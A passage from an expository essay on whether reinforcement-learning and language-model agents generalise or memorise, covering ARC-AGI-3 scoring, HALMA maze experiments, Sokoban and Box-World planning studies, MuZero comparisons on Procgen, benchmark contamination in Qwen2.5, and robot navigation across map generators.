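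For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If an even number did, the foundation uses the higher of the two middle counts. Only two of the 14 players completed the last level of bp35, so its baseline is the action count of the slower one, who still did better than the 12 who didn't complete it.

The foundation originally used the second-best player as the baseline. It changed this in April 2026 because, in at least one level, a single early choice could decide whether a player could still finish in the fewest actions, so the baseline depended too much on luck.

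### Scoring by the number of actions

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* defines the score for a completed level as:

level score = (human baseline ÷ agent's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

An unfinished level scores 0. Squaring makes the penalty for wasted actions steeper, so an agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% instead of 50%. The game score is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, and so on:

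game score = sum of (level number × level score) ÷ sum of all level numbers

The game score also can't exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight. The final score is the average over all games.

Suppose a game had only two levels, with human baselines of 20 and 40 actions. The table shows the results for three agents.

| Agent | Actions, level 1 | Actions, level 2 | Score, level 1 | Score, level 2 | Game score |
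|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 51% |
| B | 10 | Not finished | 1.15 | 0 | 33% |
| C | 10 | 42 | 1.15 | 0.91 | 99% |

Agent A's game score is (1 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.64) ÷ 3 = 51%. Agent B's score is capped at 33% because it completed only the first level, which has one third of the weight. Without the cap, its score would be 1.15 ÷ 3 = 38%, because it was twice as fast as the baseline on that level. Agent C completed both levels, and its fast first level almost makes up for being slightly slow on the second.

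This formula counts exploratory actions the same as actions that carry out a plan, starting from the agent's first contact with the game. Restarting a level also counts as an action, as Rodionov (2026) notes in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*. In its official tests, the foundation stops an agent that has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, because completing the level would then earn only 4% of full marks.

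The formula is less informative about very good agents, because an agent that already matches the baseline everywhere can become more efficient without scoring higher. In *Tycho*, Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026) found that similar high scores could reflect very different numbers of actions, and they compared their agents directly with recordings of human players.

### Hand-made and generated games

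Making games by hand is slow and expensive. The studio's developers each worked on three or four games at a time, and often found it harder to think of a new game than to program it. Only 135 of the 414 candidates, about a third, would fit in the final set. The test players received between $115 and $140 per session, so if each of the 486 came once, their basic fees totalled between $56,000 and $68,000.

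The small supply of games also limits how precisely the benchmark can measure an agent. If an agent's scores on individual games have a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, its average over 55 games has a standard error of about 5 points. Two agents a few points apart could easily rank in the opposite order on another 55 games of the same kind. CoinRun's designers could reduce this kind of error by generating more levels.

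A leak does more damage to hand-made games than to random levels, because a designer can replace a random level at once but needs a new idea for a new game. The foundation's claim in its prize announcement that the games "can't be memorized" because of the hidden set (ARC Prize, 2026) holds only for games that stay hidden. Academic researchers generally can't get the private sets (*Schema*, 2026), so they test on the 25 public games. In *VISTA*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested models released after the public games on those games, and could not rule out that the games were in the training data.

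A generator could supply any number of games, but they would all combine rules its programmers had put in. An agent that trained on enough of them could learn those rules, and each test game would then be a new combination of familiar parts. Developers can also use generators to prepare agents for hand-made tests. *ARC-AGI-3* warns against training on large numbers of artificial lookalike games, and the official leaderboard is meant for systems without such preparation.

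Generated games would also need human testing, because a program can check whether a level has a solution but not whether people can work out the rules without instructions. Designers could test only a sample of the generated games, but some of the others might be unfair. Hand-made games seem worth the expense for testing whether agents can discover rules, as long as the games stay secret. Generated games are better for measuring small differences between agents.

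### Do designers have habits an agent can learn?

A critic can object that games from one studio may share patterns, as levels from one generator do. *ARC-AGI-3* credits fewer than 20 people with designing and building the games, and they all followed the same guidelines. They would tend to reuse certain ideas, such as keys that open exits or buttons that move platforms. They also grew up with existing video games, which feature in the internet text and pictures that language models learn from. A model may therefore know a good deal about how such a game is likely to work before its first move.

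In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) asked people to think aloud while playing the public games. They compared what people said in 144 successful runs with what language models wrote in their reasoning in 119 successful runs. People likened the game to something familiar in 26% of runs, and models did so in 22%. One model related a game to peg solitaire, and another recognised the puzzle Lights Out.

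This supports the objection only up to a point. Liu and colleagues also recorded when players first understood each mechanic. People understood 4% of the mechanics before seeing them in action, and the models understood between 7% and 11%, depending on the system, so players learned most of the rules during the game. Familiar ideas can also mislead. One person mistook an object for a teleporting pipe from the *Mario* games and dropped the idea when it didn't work. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) warns that a model with the wrong idea about a game may keep interpreting what it sees in a way that confirms it.

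The private games provide some protection because they differ from the public ones, but the same studio made both sets under the same guidelines. Games from an independent team that had never seen the studio's work would be a better check. If agents did much worse on those games while people did equally well, that would suggest the agents had learned the studio's habits. Another approach, which Liu and colleagues suggest, is to include rules that contradict common sense. People would probably find such games harder too, so designers would need to measure a new human baseline.

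### Does counting actions ignore computation?

The score counts only the agent's actions in the game, not its reasoning or the programs it runs. *Memento 3* (2026) notes that an agent can build a model of a game and replay moves inside it without adding to its action count. An agent could therefore try a million moves in its model, then play the best twenty in the real game. A person without a computer can't do this, so a person and an agent with the same score may have put in different amounts of effort.

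The difference in effort between models and people can be large. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels in one set-up. Its overall score depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. Its runs on the semi-private set cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each, or $315 to $905 per game. The foundation paid people about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Running on GPT-5.6 Sol, Han and colleagues' system used an average of 30.7 million tokens (the small pieces of text or image that a model processes) per public game.

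The foundation chose to count actions because this allows a direct comparison between people and machines and shows how much experience each needed. It reports the cost of each run separately on its leaderboard. Its competition on Kaggle also limits hardware and time. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that had to play on a single graphics processor within nine hours.

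This is a serious objection to any claim that an agent learns as efficiently as a person, but it matters less for telling understanding from memorising. An agent gains nothing from searching a copy of the game unless the copy follows the real rules, and in a new game it has to work out those rules from its own moves. However much computation it uses, it still needs to predict what an action will do, which model-free agents don't explicitly learn.

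## Do model-free agents fail because of their design or their training data?

Most of the agents that failed on new levels in the early experiments were model-free, so their design may be the cause. Such agents don't learn to predict what their actions do, so they may be unable to work out how to act in situations that training did not cover. Based on results from HALMA, their maze game with coloured digits, Xie and colleagues argue that model-free agents fail to generalise their understanding even with generic inductive biases (built-in tendencies of a network that are not specific to the task, such as memory or attention).

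Other researchers blame the training levels. Model-free CoinRun agents failed a third of new levels after training on 100 levels, but solved 98% after training on 16,000. These researchers think agents memorise when they see too little variety, and that a model-based agent trained on the same few levels would memorise too.

Learning a model can also hurt performance, because an agent that plans with a wrong model can do worse than one that never predicts anything. *World Models* (2026), a survey, notes that model-free agents give up some useful structure but avoid the failures that come from relying on predictions many steps ahead.

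### Seven agents and 100 mazes

Xie and colleagues trained seven agents on 100 mazes with TD3, a standard model-free algorithm in which one part of the agent chooses actions and another estimates their value. Each agent trained for 2,000 episodes of at most 500 moves, or about 20 episodes per maze and no more than a million moves in total.

Four agents received the contents of the panel as symbols:

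- a plain network without memory
- a network with an LSTM, a kind of memory that the network updates after every move
- a Transformer, which uses attention to compare every item on the panel with every other
- a Transformer with an LSTM

The other three received the panel as an image. Two passed it through a convolutional network, one to a plain network and the other to a Transformer. The third used SPACE, a vision network that the researchers had first trained to split the panel into separate objects. The image-based agents could take only one step of up to three squares per move, because they learned little when they could combine several steps. The symbol-based agents could combine up to five steps per move.

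The table shows the percentage of attempts that reached the goal. For the dynamic tests, it gives the lowest and highest scores among the seven types, leaving out any that HALMA's program could not generate. The last column gives efficiency in the same tests, relative to a perfect player.

| Agent | Training mazes | Random split | Dynamic tests | Efficiency, dynamic tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 99 | 51 | 0–55 | 0–20 |
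| LSTM | 57 | 58 | 45–100 | 17–52 |
| Transformer | 94 | 83 | 25–50 | 6–18 |
| Transformer with LSTM | 72 | 54 | 42–78 | 22–36 |
| Images, plain network | 76 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Images, Transformer | 58 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Images, SPACE | 16 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The plain network seems to have memorised its training mazes, since it reached nearly every goal in them but only half the goals in new random mazes. The LSTM agent has no gap between its training and random-split scores, but it never mastered its training mazes. It still did better than the plain network in almost all the dynamic tests. Xie and colleagues suggest that its memory helped it get out of dead ends after it missed a hint, which would let it reach more goals without understanding the digits any better.

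According to an appendix to the paper, most agents did almost equally well on training and random-split mazes, but in the published results only the LSTM agent did.

Efficiency was low even in the training mazes, where no agent scored above 72%. In the dynamic tests, only the LSTM agent passed 50%, and only on one test. Xie and colleagues conclude that the agents did not understand the game, relying more on these figures than on the goals reached.

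### Other explanations for the low scores

Several features of the experiment make it hard to attribute the agents' failure to their model-free design. The most basic is that the researchers tested no model-based agents or people. If a model-based agent had also scored 40% after 100 mazes, the result would reflect the small training set or the difficulty of the game.

The image-based agents' scores of zero are weak evidence about how they handle unfamiliar digit pairs, because their performance had already collapsed in ordinary new mazes. Their main problem was probably reading the panel, and if an agent can't tell a 3 from a 5, the test can't show whether it knows which is smaller. A simple classifier trained on SPACE's internal representation of each digit identified the colour correctly 60% of the time and the numeral 51% of the time.

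The test mazes had deeper dead ends than the training mazes, which could explain part of the drop in performance from training. Depth is less likely to explain why the symbol-based Transformer reached 83% of goals in the random split but at most 50% in the dynamic tests, since the paper describes the same depth for all test mazes. This second drop is some of the best evidence that unfamiliar pairs hurt performance.

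However, the dynamic scores seem to depend on few results. The researchers report using 150 mazes for each test, but every dynamic goal score is a multiple of one sixtieth, and the published spreads between seeds fit scores that moved in steps of 5 percentage points. This pattern would be very unlikely with 150 mazes per seed, but about 20 all-or-nothing results per seed, or 60 in total, would produce it exactly. In that case, chance alone would typically shift a score of 50% by about 6 points, so small differences between agents are not good evidence that one is better. The researchers also reported only the best of five training runs for each agent, so readers can't tell how often training produced a worse agent.

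### More mazes and shorter moves

*HALMA* also reports a more direct test, in which the researchers trained the four symbol-based agents on 300, 500 and 1,000 mazes as well as 100. Averaged over the dynamic tests, the agents reached between 30% and 60% of goals after training on 100 mazes, and all four reached about 80% after training on 1,000. The differences between the designs disappeared from 300 mazes upwards.

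This is strong evidence that the small training set caused much of the failure. The plain network, which has neither memory nor attention, caught up with the others just by training on more mazes. Even 1,000 mazes cover only about 0.14% of the possible paths. But the dynamic tests changed along with the training set, because more training mazes leave fewer unfamiliar pairs to test.

The other measures improved less. Efficiency rose to about 50% at best, and the share of valid moves showed no clear trend in the dynamic tests. Agents reached more goals but still wasted moves, which supports Xie and colleagues' view that more data did not give the agents a full understanding of the game.

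An efficiency of 50% is not as poor as it sounds for an agent without memory. In the paper's worked example, a perfect player needs eight moves on its first attempt and five on later ones, when it combines four of the moves into one. An agent that reads every digit correctly but has no memory needs eight every time. Over ten attempts, its efficiency is:

(1 × 8/8 + 9 × 5/8) ÷ 10 = 66%

No amount of training would get this agent to 100% in that maze. That limit doesn't apply to the agents with an LSTM, which could have remembered the route, yet they reached only about 45% with 1,000 mazes. They either failed to remember it or failed to combine the moves.

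The researchers' other experiment suggests that combining steps in one move was a large part of the problem. When they limited the symbol-based agents to one step per move, those with memory or attention generalised well in both the random-split and the dynamic tests. With one step, an agent chooses from 4 directions and 4 step sizes, which gives 16 options. With five steps, it has 4 × 4⁵ = 4,096 options, many of which have the same effect.

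Xie and colleagues regard the single-step game as too easy, because they want to know whether an agent can work out which of many possible moves a digit allows. That aim is reasonable, but the agents could handle unfamiliar digit pairs in this game, where the choice of moves was simple. This is evidence against the claim that model-free agents are generally unable to apply what they know to new cases.

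### Planning without a model in Sokoban

HALMA was partly a response to claims that model-free agents can learn to plan. The best-known evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The game therefore seemed to require an agent that could look ahead. In *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the model-free agents used for comparison solved fewer than 60% of levels after a billion training steps.

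Two years later, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, reported a model-free agent that solved 99% of held-out levels after the same number of steps. It had trained on 900,000 levels. Its network stores its memory as a grid that lines up with the board, and it updates that memory three times before every move:

new memory = f(f(f(old memory, picture), picture), picture)

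Here f is the same stack of three memory modules each time. Repeating it lets information spread across the board before the agent acts, but the network has no built-in procedure for searching through possible moves.

Most alternatives did worse on the same held-out levels. A very large convolutional network solved 96% and a smaller one 92%. A rerun of the 2017 agent, which uses a learned model to predict the results of its actions, solved 84%. It had solved 90% in the original study, where its model was partly trained in advance and every training level was new. An LSTM whose memory did not follow the layout of the board solved 74%. Two networks built to imitate planning algorithms solved 56% and 57%. Design therefore mattered a great deal, but the better results did not come from having a model or a planning structure.

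Guez and colleagues also trained agents on fewer levels. With 10,000, the gap in solve rate between training and held-out levels was 6.5 percentage points for the full network and 33.5 for a version with one memory module and one update per move. The full network has only about 17% more weights but does roughly three times as much computation, so the extra computation may have helped it more than the extra storage. With 1,000 levels, agents solved fewer even of the levels they had trained on. The researchers think a small set has too few easy levels for an agent to start learning from.

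Two other tests changed more than the layout. After training on levels with four boxes, the full network lost only 3.5 points on levels with seven, while the small one lost 18.5 and the 2017 agent had lost 34. The researchers also forced trained agents to wait for up to ten steps at the start of a level. This raised the success of the networks with grid memory by about 5% on harder levels, but did not help a simple LSTM. Waiting would not help an agent that only looked up stored moves, so the result suggests that the networks with grid memory used the extra steps for computation.

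Later research examined the internal workings of such networks. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found an internal plan that predicts the agent's moves about 50 steps ahead and influences what it does. The agent sometimes paces in circles at the start of a level, which gives the network more time to compute, and training rewards this habit. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives examples of an agent trained on levels with four boxes forming plans in levels with five or six.

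These findings weaken the argument that model-free agents fail because of their design, since "model-free" describes how an agent learns, not everything its network computes. Xie and colleagues fairly objected that nobody had tested such agents after very limited training in a game with a rich set of concepts. The smallest Sokoban training set was ten times the size of HALMA's, and a Sokoban player can see the whole board. But the HALMA experiments did not test the network that Guez and colleagues designed, so they don't show that it would fail.

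### What attention added in Box-World

HALMA borrowed its Transformer design from an earlier success, *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues, 2018). That paper tested attention in Box-World, a room of 12 by 12 squares with coloured keys and locked boxes. Each key opens a lock of the same colour and works only once. Most boxes contain another key, and one contains the gem the agent needs. Opening a wrong box uses up a key and makes the level unsolvable.

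Attention treats every square of the picture as an item and updates its description with information from all the others:

update for item i = sum over all items j of weight(i, j) × information from j

The weights for each item add up to 1. If a red key gives a weight of 0.9 to the red lock, its updated description depends mostly on that lock, however far away it is. The network uses the same calculation for every pair of items, so a rule it learns from some keys and locks can apply to others. In the trained network, the researchers found that keys gave most of their weight to the locks they could open.

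The agent with attention and the control agent were both model-free and used the same learning algorithm, but the control agent had extra convolutional layers in place of attention. Training levels required opening at most four boxes in sequence. The researchers tested the agents on longer sequences, and on key and lock combinations that had never led to the gem in training.

| Test | With attention | Without attention |
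|---|---|---|
| Training levels | Over 98% | Under 75% |
| 6 boxes in sequence | Over 88% | 5% |
| 8 or 10 boxes in sequence | Over 88% | 0% |
| New key and lock combinations | 97% | 13% |

Here, a generic inductive bias clearly helped a model-free agent generalise. But the test of new combinations is milder than HALMA's dynamic tests. The combinations appeared in training, on paths that led to dead ends, so the agent could have learned what they did. The matching colours also gave it a simple rule to follow. The longer sequences are more impressive, because no training level required more than four boxes.

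In HALMA, the same kind of network reached no more than half the goals in any dynamic test. One possible reason is that the map is hidden, so an agent with attention but no memory can't keep track of where it has been. The agents may also have had too little training. Guez and colleagues found that Zambaldi and colleagues' agent solved fewer than 10% of Box-World levels after 200 million steps, although it eventually learned the game well. HALMA's agents made at most a million moves. Xie and colleagues say that their agents had stopped improving by then, but learning can also level off because the training mazes aren't varied enough.

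### The same agent with and without a model

The fairest comparison of model-based and model-free agents is in Anand, Walker and colleagues' *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021). They started with MuZero, a model-based agent that learns to predict future rewards, values and its own choice of actions, and searches through these predictions before each move. They then built a model-free version that uses Q-learning but has the same network design, program and method of replaying past experience.

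The agents trained on 500 hard levels of each Procgen game for 30 million frames. Some versions had an extra learning task, either reconstructing the picture on the screen or predicting their own future internal representation. The twin also learned from a model but did not use it to choose its moves. Scores are averages over the 16 games on Procgen's normalised scale.

| Agent | Searches with a model | Training levels | Held-out levels |
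|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Q-learning, learns a model | No | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Q-learning, learns a model and reconstructs pictures | No | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| MuZero | Yes | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| MuZero, reconstructs pictures | Yes | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| MuZero, predicts its own representation | Yes | 0.79 | 0.64 |

MuZero scored 0.14 higher on held-out levels than a matching model-free agent. Training the model-free agent to learn a model, without using it to choose moves, closed about two thirds of that gap. When the agent was also trained to reconstruct images, it scored about as well as the basic MuZero. Learning to predict evidently improves the features a network extracts from a game, even if the agent never plans.

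The results also depend on whether one compares held-out scores or generalisation gaps. The basic MuZero had a higher held-out score than the twin but a larger generalisation gap, 0.22 against 0.15, because its training score exceeded the twin's by even more. It learned the games better but did not transfer a larger share of that learning to new levels. The version that predicts its own representation improved on the basic MuZero on both measures.

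Anand and colleagues then varied the number of training levels. MuZero's training score stayed between 0.71 and 0.73, but its held-out score rose from 0.07 with 10 levels to 0.29 with 100, 0.50 with 500 and 0.68 with an unlimited supply. A model-based agent can therefore memorise a small set of levels just as a model-free one can. The extra learning tasks barely helped with 10 levels, and the best version scored only 0.13. Going from 100 to 500 levels raised MuZero's held-out score by 0.21, a larger gain than switching from Q-learning to MuZero gave with 500 levels. This comparison is approximate because the researchers ran only one training job for each of the two smallest sets.

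In some games, having a model did not help. Every version of both agents scored below zero on held-out levels of *Maze*, which is worse than a policy that sees nothing. In *FruitBot*, MuZero scored 0.31 and its model-free counterpart scored 0.69. The researchers think that MuZero's model was inaccurate in such games and that its errors built up during planning, since reconstructing pictures raised its *FruitBot* score to 0.57.

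The agent's design seemed to matter more when the goal changed. In Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, agents trained on ten tasks and then attempted new ones without practice. MuZero succeeded in 26.5% of attempts and the Q-learning agent in 6.8%, although both had succeeded in at least 85% during training. After training on 45 tasks, the difference was smaller (17.7% against 10.8%). A model of how objects move remains useful when the reward changes, but the agent still has to find out what is now rewarded.

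### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*Imagined Autocurricula* gave both kinds of agent the same data, a recording of a million moves on 200 levels of each of seven Procgen games. Six model-free methods learned directly from the recordings. The model-based agents practised inside a model trained on the recordings and never played the real game during training. In one version, practice started from random situations, while in the full version it started more often from situations where the agent seemed to have most to learn. The table shows average rewards on held-out levels and includes only the best model-free method for each game.

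| Game | Best model-free method | Model, random practice | Model, selected practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CoinRun* | 5.31 | 5.36 | 6.20 |
| *Ninja* | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.15 |
| *Jumper* | 3.92 | 4.11 | 5.78 |
| *Maze* | 4.32 | 4.62 | 5.41 |
| *CaveFlyer* | 3.12 | 3.02 | 3.87 |
| *Heist* | 2.10 | 2.19 | 2.91 |
| *Miner* | 4.68 | 4.55 | 5.61 |

Agents that trained inside a model did about as well as the best model-free methods when their practice was random, and clearly improved when it was chosen. A learned model makes that choice possible when the real game is unavailable, but an agent with access to the real generator could also choose its levels without learning a model. The experiment is therefore better evidence that learned models are useful as a source of practice than that agents need to predict in order to generalise.

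A learned model can also fail in a new place. *Before We Adapt* (2026) trained two model-based agents in one part of a four-room grid and measured how well their models predicted the next step in the other rooms. The models' predictions were much more stable when they received distances than when they received positions, and fell in between when they received both. Someone who learns a house as "the wall is at square 12" has to start again in the next house, but "the wall is three steps ahead" still makes sense there. The rooms differed in both location and layout, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of the two.

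HALMA's panels already describe the maze in distances, which might suit a model-based agent well. But the format can't be enough on its own, because the model-free agents that received the same distances as symbols still struggled after 100 mazes.

Blüml and colleagues tested agents on HackAtari's altered Atari games and found that changing an agent's network or how it makes decisions mattered more than changing its learning algorithm. None of the agents was model-based, so the results don't show whether model-based agents would have done better.

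In these experiments, training data mattered more than design in whether agents coped with new layouts. Training on more levels helped every kind of agent in HALMA and Procgen, and a model-based agent trained on ten levels did barely better on new ones than a policy that receives no observations. Design still affects how much an agent benefits from a given number of levels, but the features that helped were often ones a model-free agent can have, such as attention or repeated computation. The case for using a model is strongest when the goal changes, but the evidence for this comes from one set of robot tasks on which every agent scored low.

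### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could answer this question directly by running HALMA with matched agents like those Anand and colleagues built. One agent would be model-free, another would learn a model without using it to choose moves, and a third would plan with its model. All three would have the same network, memory and available moves. Each would train on the same sets of 100, 300, 1,000 and 10,000 mazes, for the same number of moves.

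The agents could still see different digit pairs in the same mazes. To prevent this, the researchers could train them all on the same recording, as *Imagined Autocurricula* did. Or they could let the agents explore freely in larger mazes and test them only on pairs that no agent had seen.

Every test maze with an unfamiliar pair would need a partner with a familiar one, matched for route length, depth of dead ends and how rare the digits were in training. The result of interest is then the cost of unfamiliarity:

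cost = score with familiar pairs − score with unfamiliar pairs

Suppose that, after training on 100 mazes, the model-free agent scores 85% with familiar pairs and 45% with unfamiliar ones, while the planning agent scores 85% and 80%. The model-free agent's score drops by 40 points and the planning agent's by 5, and since the agents differ only in design, design must be the reason. If instead both scores drop by 40 points after 100 mazes and by 5 after 1,000, the small training set caused the larger drop. If both drops shrink as the training set grows, but the planning agent's shrinks sooner, a model reduces the amount of data an agent needs but isn't essential.

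The researchers would have to report the average of all training runs, not the best one, and use at least 1,000 different mazes per test to keep the typical sampling error below 2 points. They should also ask people to play from the same panels, since a low score means little if people can't do better. Based on existing results, the third outcome is the most likely for goals reached. Efficiency is harder to predict, because the agents in HALMA stayed near 50% with ten times the data and nobody has published a score for a model-based agent in the same mazes.

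## Can enough training levels replace understanding?

Training on more levels helped almost every kind of agent described so far, including those in HALMA. This may be because the agents learned the structure that the levels share, or because the training set became so dense that every new level closely resembled a training level.

Near neighbours build up quickly, even in the five-by-five maze. Moving one of the five walls to one of the 18 free squares gives 90 similar layouts. Suppose 60 of these are playable, out of 500,000 playable mazes in all. If an agent trains on N different mazes, the chance that a random test maze has at least one near neighbour among them is:

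P(neighbour) = 1 − (1 − N ÷ 500,000)⁶⁰

| Training mazes | Test maze is an exact repeat | Test maze has a near neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 2% | 70% |
| 50,000 | 10% | 99.8% |

Suppose a policy finds the most similar training maze and replays its route. If the route crosses three squares on the way to the key, the moved wall blocks it in only 3 of 18 cases. With 10,000 training mazes, this policy would solve nearly 60% of new mazes, although only 2% of them repeat a training maze. With 50,000, it would solve more than 80%.

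The ARC Prize Foundation regards broad coverage in training as memorising at a higher level. Other researchers think it is how agents learn general skills, and some aim for it openly. In *Building2Building*, Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues (2026) generated 6,000 simulated buildings for training and testing agents that control heating and ventilation. They recommend training on a range of buildings that includes the target building, so that engineers don't need a precise model of each one. That may be enough for an owner who only wants a comfortable building, but it becomes a problem when someone takes the agent's score as evidence of how it would perform in buildings unlike those in training.

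### Synthetic puzzles and a colour code

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the static puzzles that came before ARC-AGI-3, use grids of up to 30 by 30 coloured cells. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The foundation kept the official test puzzles private and made each one different, so storing the answers to public puzzles would not help.

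*ARC-AGI-3* argues that developers could get around this protection. A developer can ask a model to invent and solve puzzles in the same style, check the answers with a program, train the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeat. After millions of puzzles, the model has practised on something close to most of the private ones, so it has much less to work out during the test. The foundation believes this has happened, by accident or on purpose.

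Its evidence is a line from the reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." The foundation had given the model grids of numbers without naming the benchmark or saying that the numbers stood for colours. The model still used the benchmark's colour code, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta.

This is good evidence that the model saw ARC puzzles in training, but weak evidence that it practised on millions of synthetic ones. The foundation has published hundreds of puzzles, and the model could have learned the colour code from those or from other people's programs for solving them. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *ARC Prize 2025* that they can't tell whether the overlap was deliberate or measure how much it raised scores. Testing the model on the same private puzzles with the numbers replaced by unfamiliar symbols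 would show how much it relies on the format, though not how much it relies on having seen similar puzzles.

Results from the foundation's 2025 competition are also mixed. The winning team relied heavily on synthetic puzzles and further trained its small model on the examples in each test puzzle. It solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, so synthetic practice was useful but far from sufficient for a model of that size. Another entry, CompressARC, trained a network from scratch on each puzzle, using no other puzzles. It solved at least 20% of ARC-AGI-1 and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. Some puzzles can therefore be solved without broad coverage in training, so a correct answer alone doesn't show that a model had it.

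### Leaked answers and fresh arithmetic

Exact copies are easier to detect than near neighbours. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for them in *Reasoning or Memorization?* after a puzzling result in language models. Developers often use reinforcement learning to improve a model's mathematics, giving a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Other researchers had found that Qwen2.5 models improved on MATH-500, a public set of 500 problems, even when the rewards were random. Llama models gained little or nothing from the same training.

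One explanation was that Qwen2.5 was so good at mathematics that almost any training helped. Another was that its training data from the internet already included the problems and answers. Wu and colleagues gave the models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often they completed the rest word for word.

| Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
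| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5 also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, often when the truncated text did not include the question. The two AIME rows are particularly useful to compare because they come from the same competition before and after the model's release. Each has only 30 problems, so the difference is six completed problems versus none.

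The researchers then wrote a generator for arithmetic problems. It combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, in calculations of 1 to 20 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of one length and tested it on 300 others, once with five steps and once with ten. Because the answers often had many decimal places, they gave partial credit for close ones:

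reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| ÷ |b|, 1)

Here a is the model's answer and b is the correct one. (The actual formula adds a tiny number to |b| to avoid dividing by zero.) If the correct answer is 50 and the model says 50.4, the reward is 1 − 0.2 − 0.004 = 0.796. The model improved steadily with correct rewards. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought no reliable gain. Performance collapsed when the rewards were reversed.

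Wu and colleagues also explain how random rewards could bring out a memorised answer. The training algorithm limits how much each word's probability can change in one update, here to 20% up or down. Random rewards tend to push a probability back up when it falls below the lower limit and back down when it rises above the upper one. But if a word already has a probability of 0.85, its upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only the upward push remains, so words the model was already likely to produce become even more likely.

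The completion test is strong evidence of a leak. The training experiment supports that conclusion less directly, because long calculations differ from competition problems in ways other than being new, and the rewards were different. The experiment also uses a random split, so it rules out leaked answers but doesn't show whether the model could solve a different kind of problem.

### Four map generators

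Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Specialization*, tested what happens when the generator changes. They trained a simulated wheeled robot to reach a goal using a laser scanner that measures the distance to nearby obstacles. The robot learned with PPO and practised on maps from four generators:

- The sparse generator scatters obstacles across an open space.
- The maze generator builds corridors with dead ends and then removes some walls.
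- The graph generator connects random points with passages that meet at irregular angles.
- The tile generator fits small pieces together into layouts such as warehouses, caverns and labyrinths.

Four policies each trained on maps from one generator, and a fifth trained on maps from all the generators. Each policy trained for 100 million steps, with new maps every million steps, so none had a small fixed set to memorise. The researchers tested every policy on 1,000 new maps from each generator and repeated the training three times. The table shows the percentage of maps on which the robot reached its goal, and the last column averages the results on generators the policy had not trained on.

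| Trained on | Sparse | Maze | Graph | Tile | Average on unfamiliar generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 99.5 | 3.3 | 49.6 | 50.5 | 34.5 |
| Maze | 84.6 | 75.1 | 65.5 | 41.9 | 64.0 |
| Graph | 93.6 | 50.9 | 96.9 | 80.4 | 75.0 |
| Tile | 98.7 | 58.9 | 93.5 | 93.4 | 83.7 |
| All four | 99.1 | 76.7 | 97.0 | 93.2 | – |

The policy trained on sparse maps would pass a random-split test almost perfectly, yet it crashed in 97% of the mazes. Despite an unlimited supply of training levels, it had learned to drive through open spaces but not to navigate in general, and training on more sparse maps would probably not have helped.

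The tile generator produces the most varied maps, and the policy trained on them did best on unfamiliar maps. But the variety may have helped by making the test maps less unfamiliar, since some of the tile maps were labyrinths.

The combined policy succeeded on 91.5% of maps on average. It did about as well on each kind of map as the policy trained only on that kind, with a quarter of the practice on it. This is a strong practical argument for broad training, but it doesn't show that the policy could handle a fifth kind of map. To find out, the researchers could train on three generators and test on the fourth.

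Some failures had little to do with training coverage. A robot that senses only its immediate surroundings can't always tell which corridor leads to the goal, however many mazes it has trained on. When the researchers gave the combined policy route directions from a standard path-planning program, its success rate rose from about 90% to 99%.

### Acting well when unsure

The best way to act in unfamiliar levels may also differ from the best way to act in training. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map. In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so it earns more reward by using the map. In new zoos it will misread some maps, and if it misreads more than 5%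 of them, looking through the windows would work better.

The researchers turned this idea into a guessing game with pictures of clothing in ten categories. The agent sees a picture and names a category. A correct guess ends the episode. After a wrong guess, the agent loses a point and can try again, up to 20 times. The researchers trained DQN, the Atari agent, on 10,000 pictures. When its first guess about a new picture was wrong, it repeated that guess until the episode ended.

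In a smaller version, suppose an agent looks at a new picture and, based on its training, should give a probability of 2/3 to "shirt", 1/6 to "coat" and 1/6 to "dress". It could use any of four strategies:

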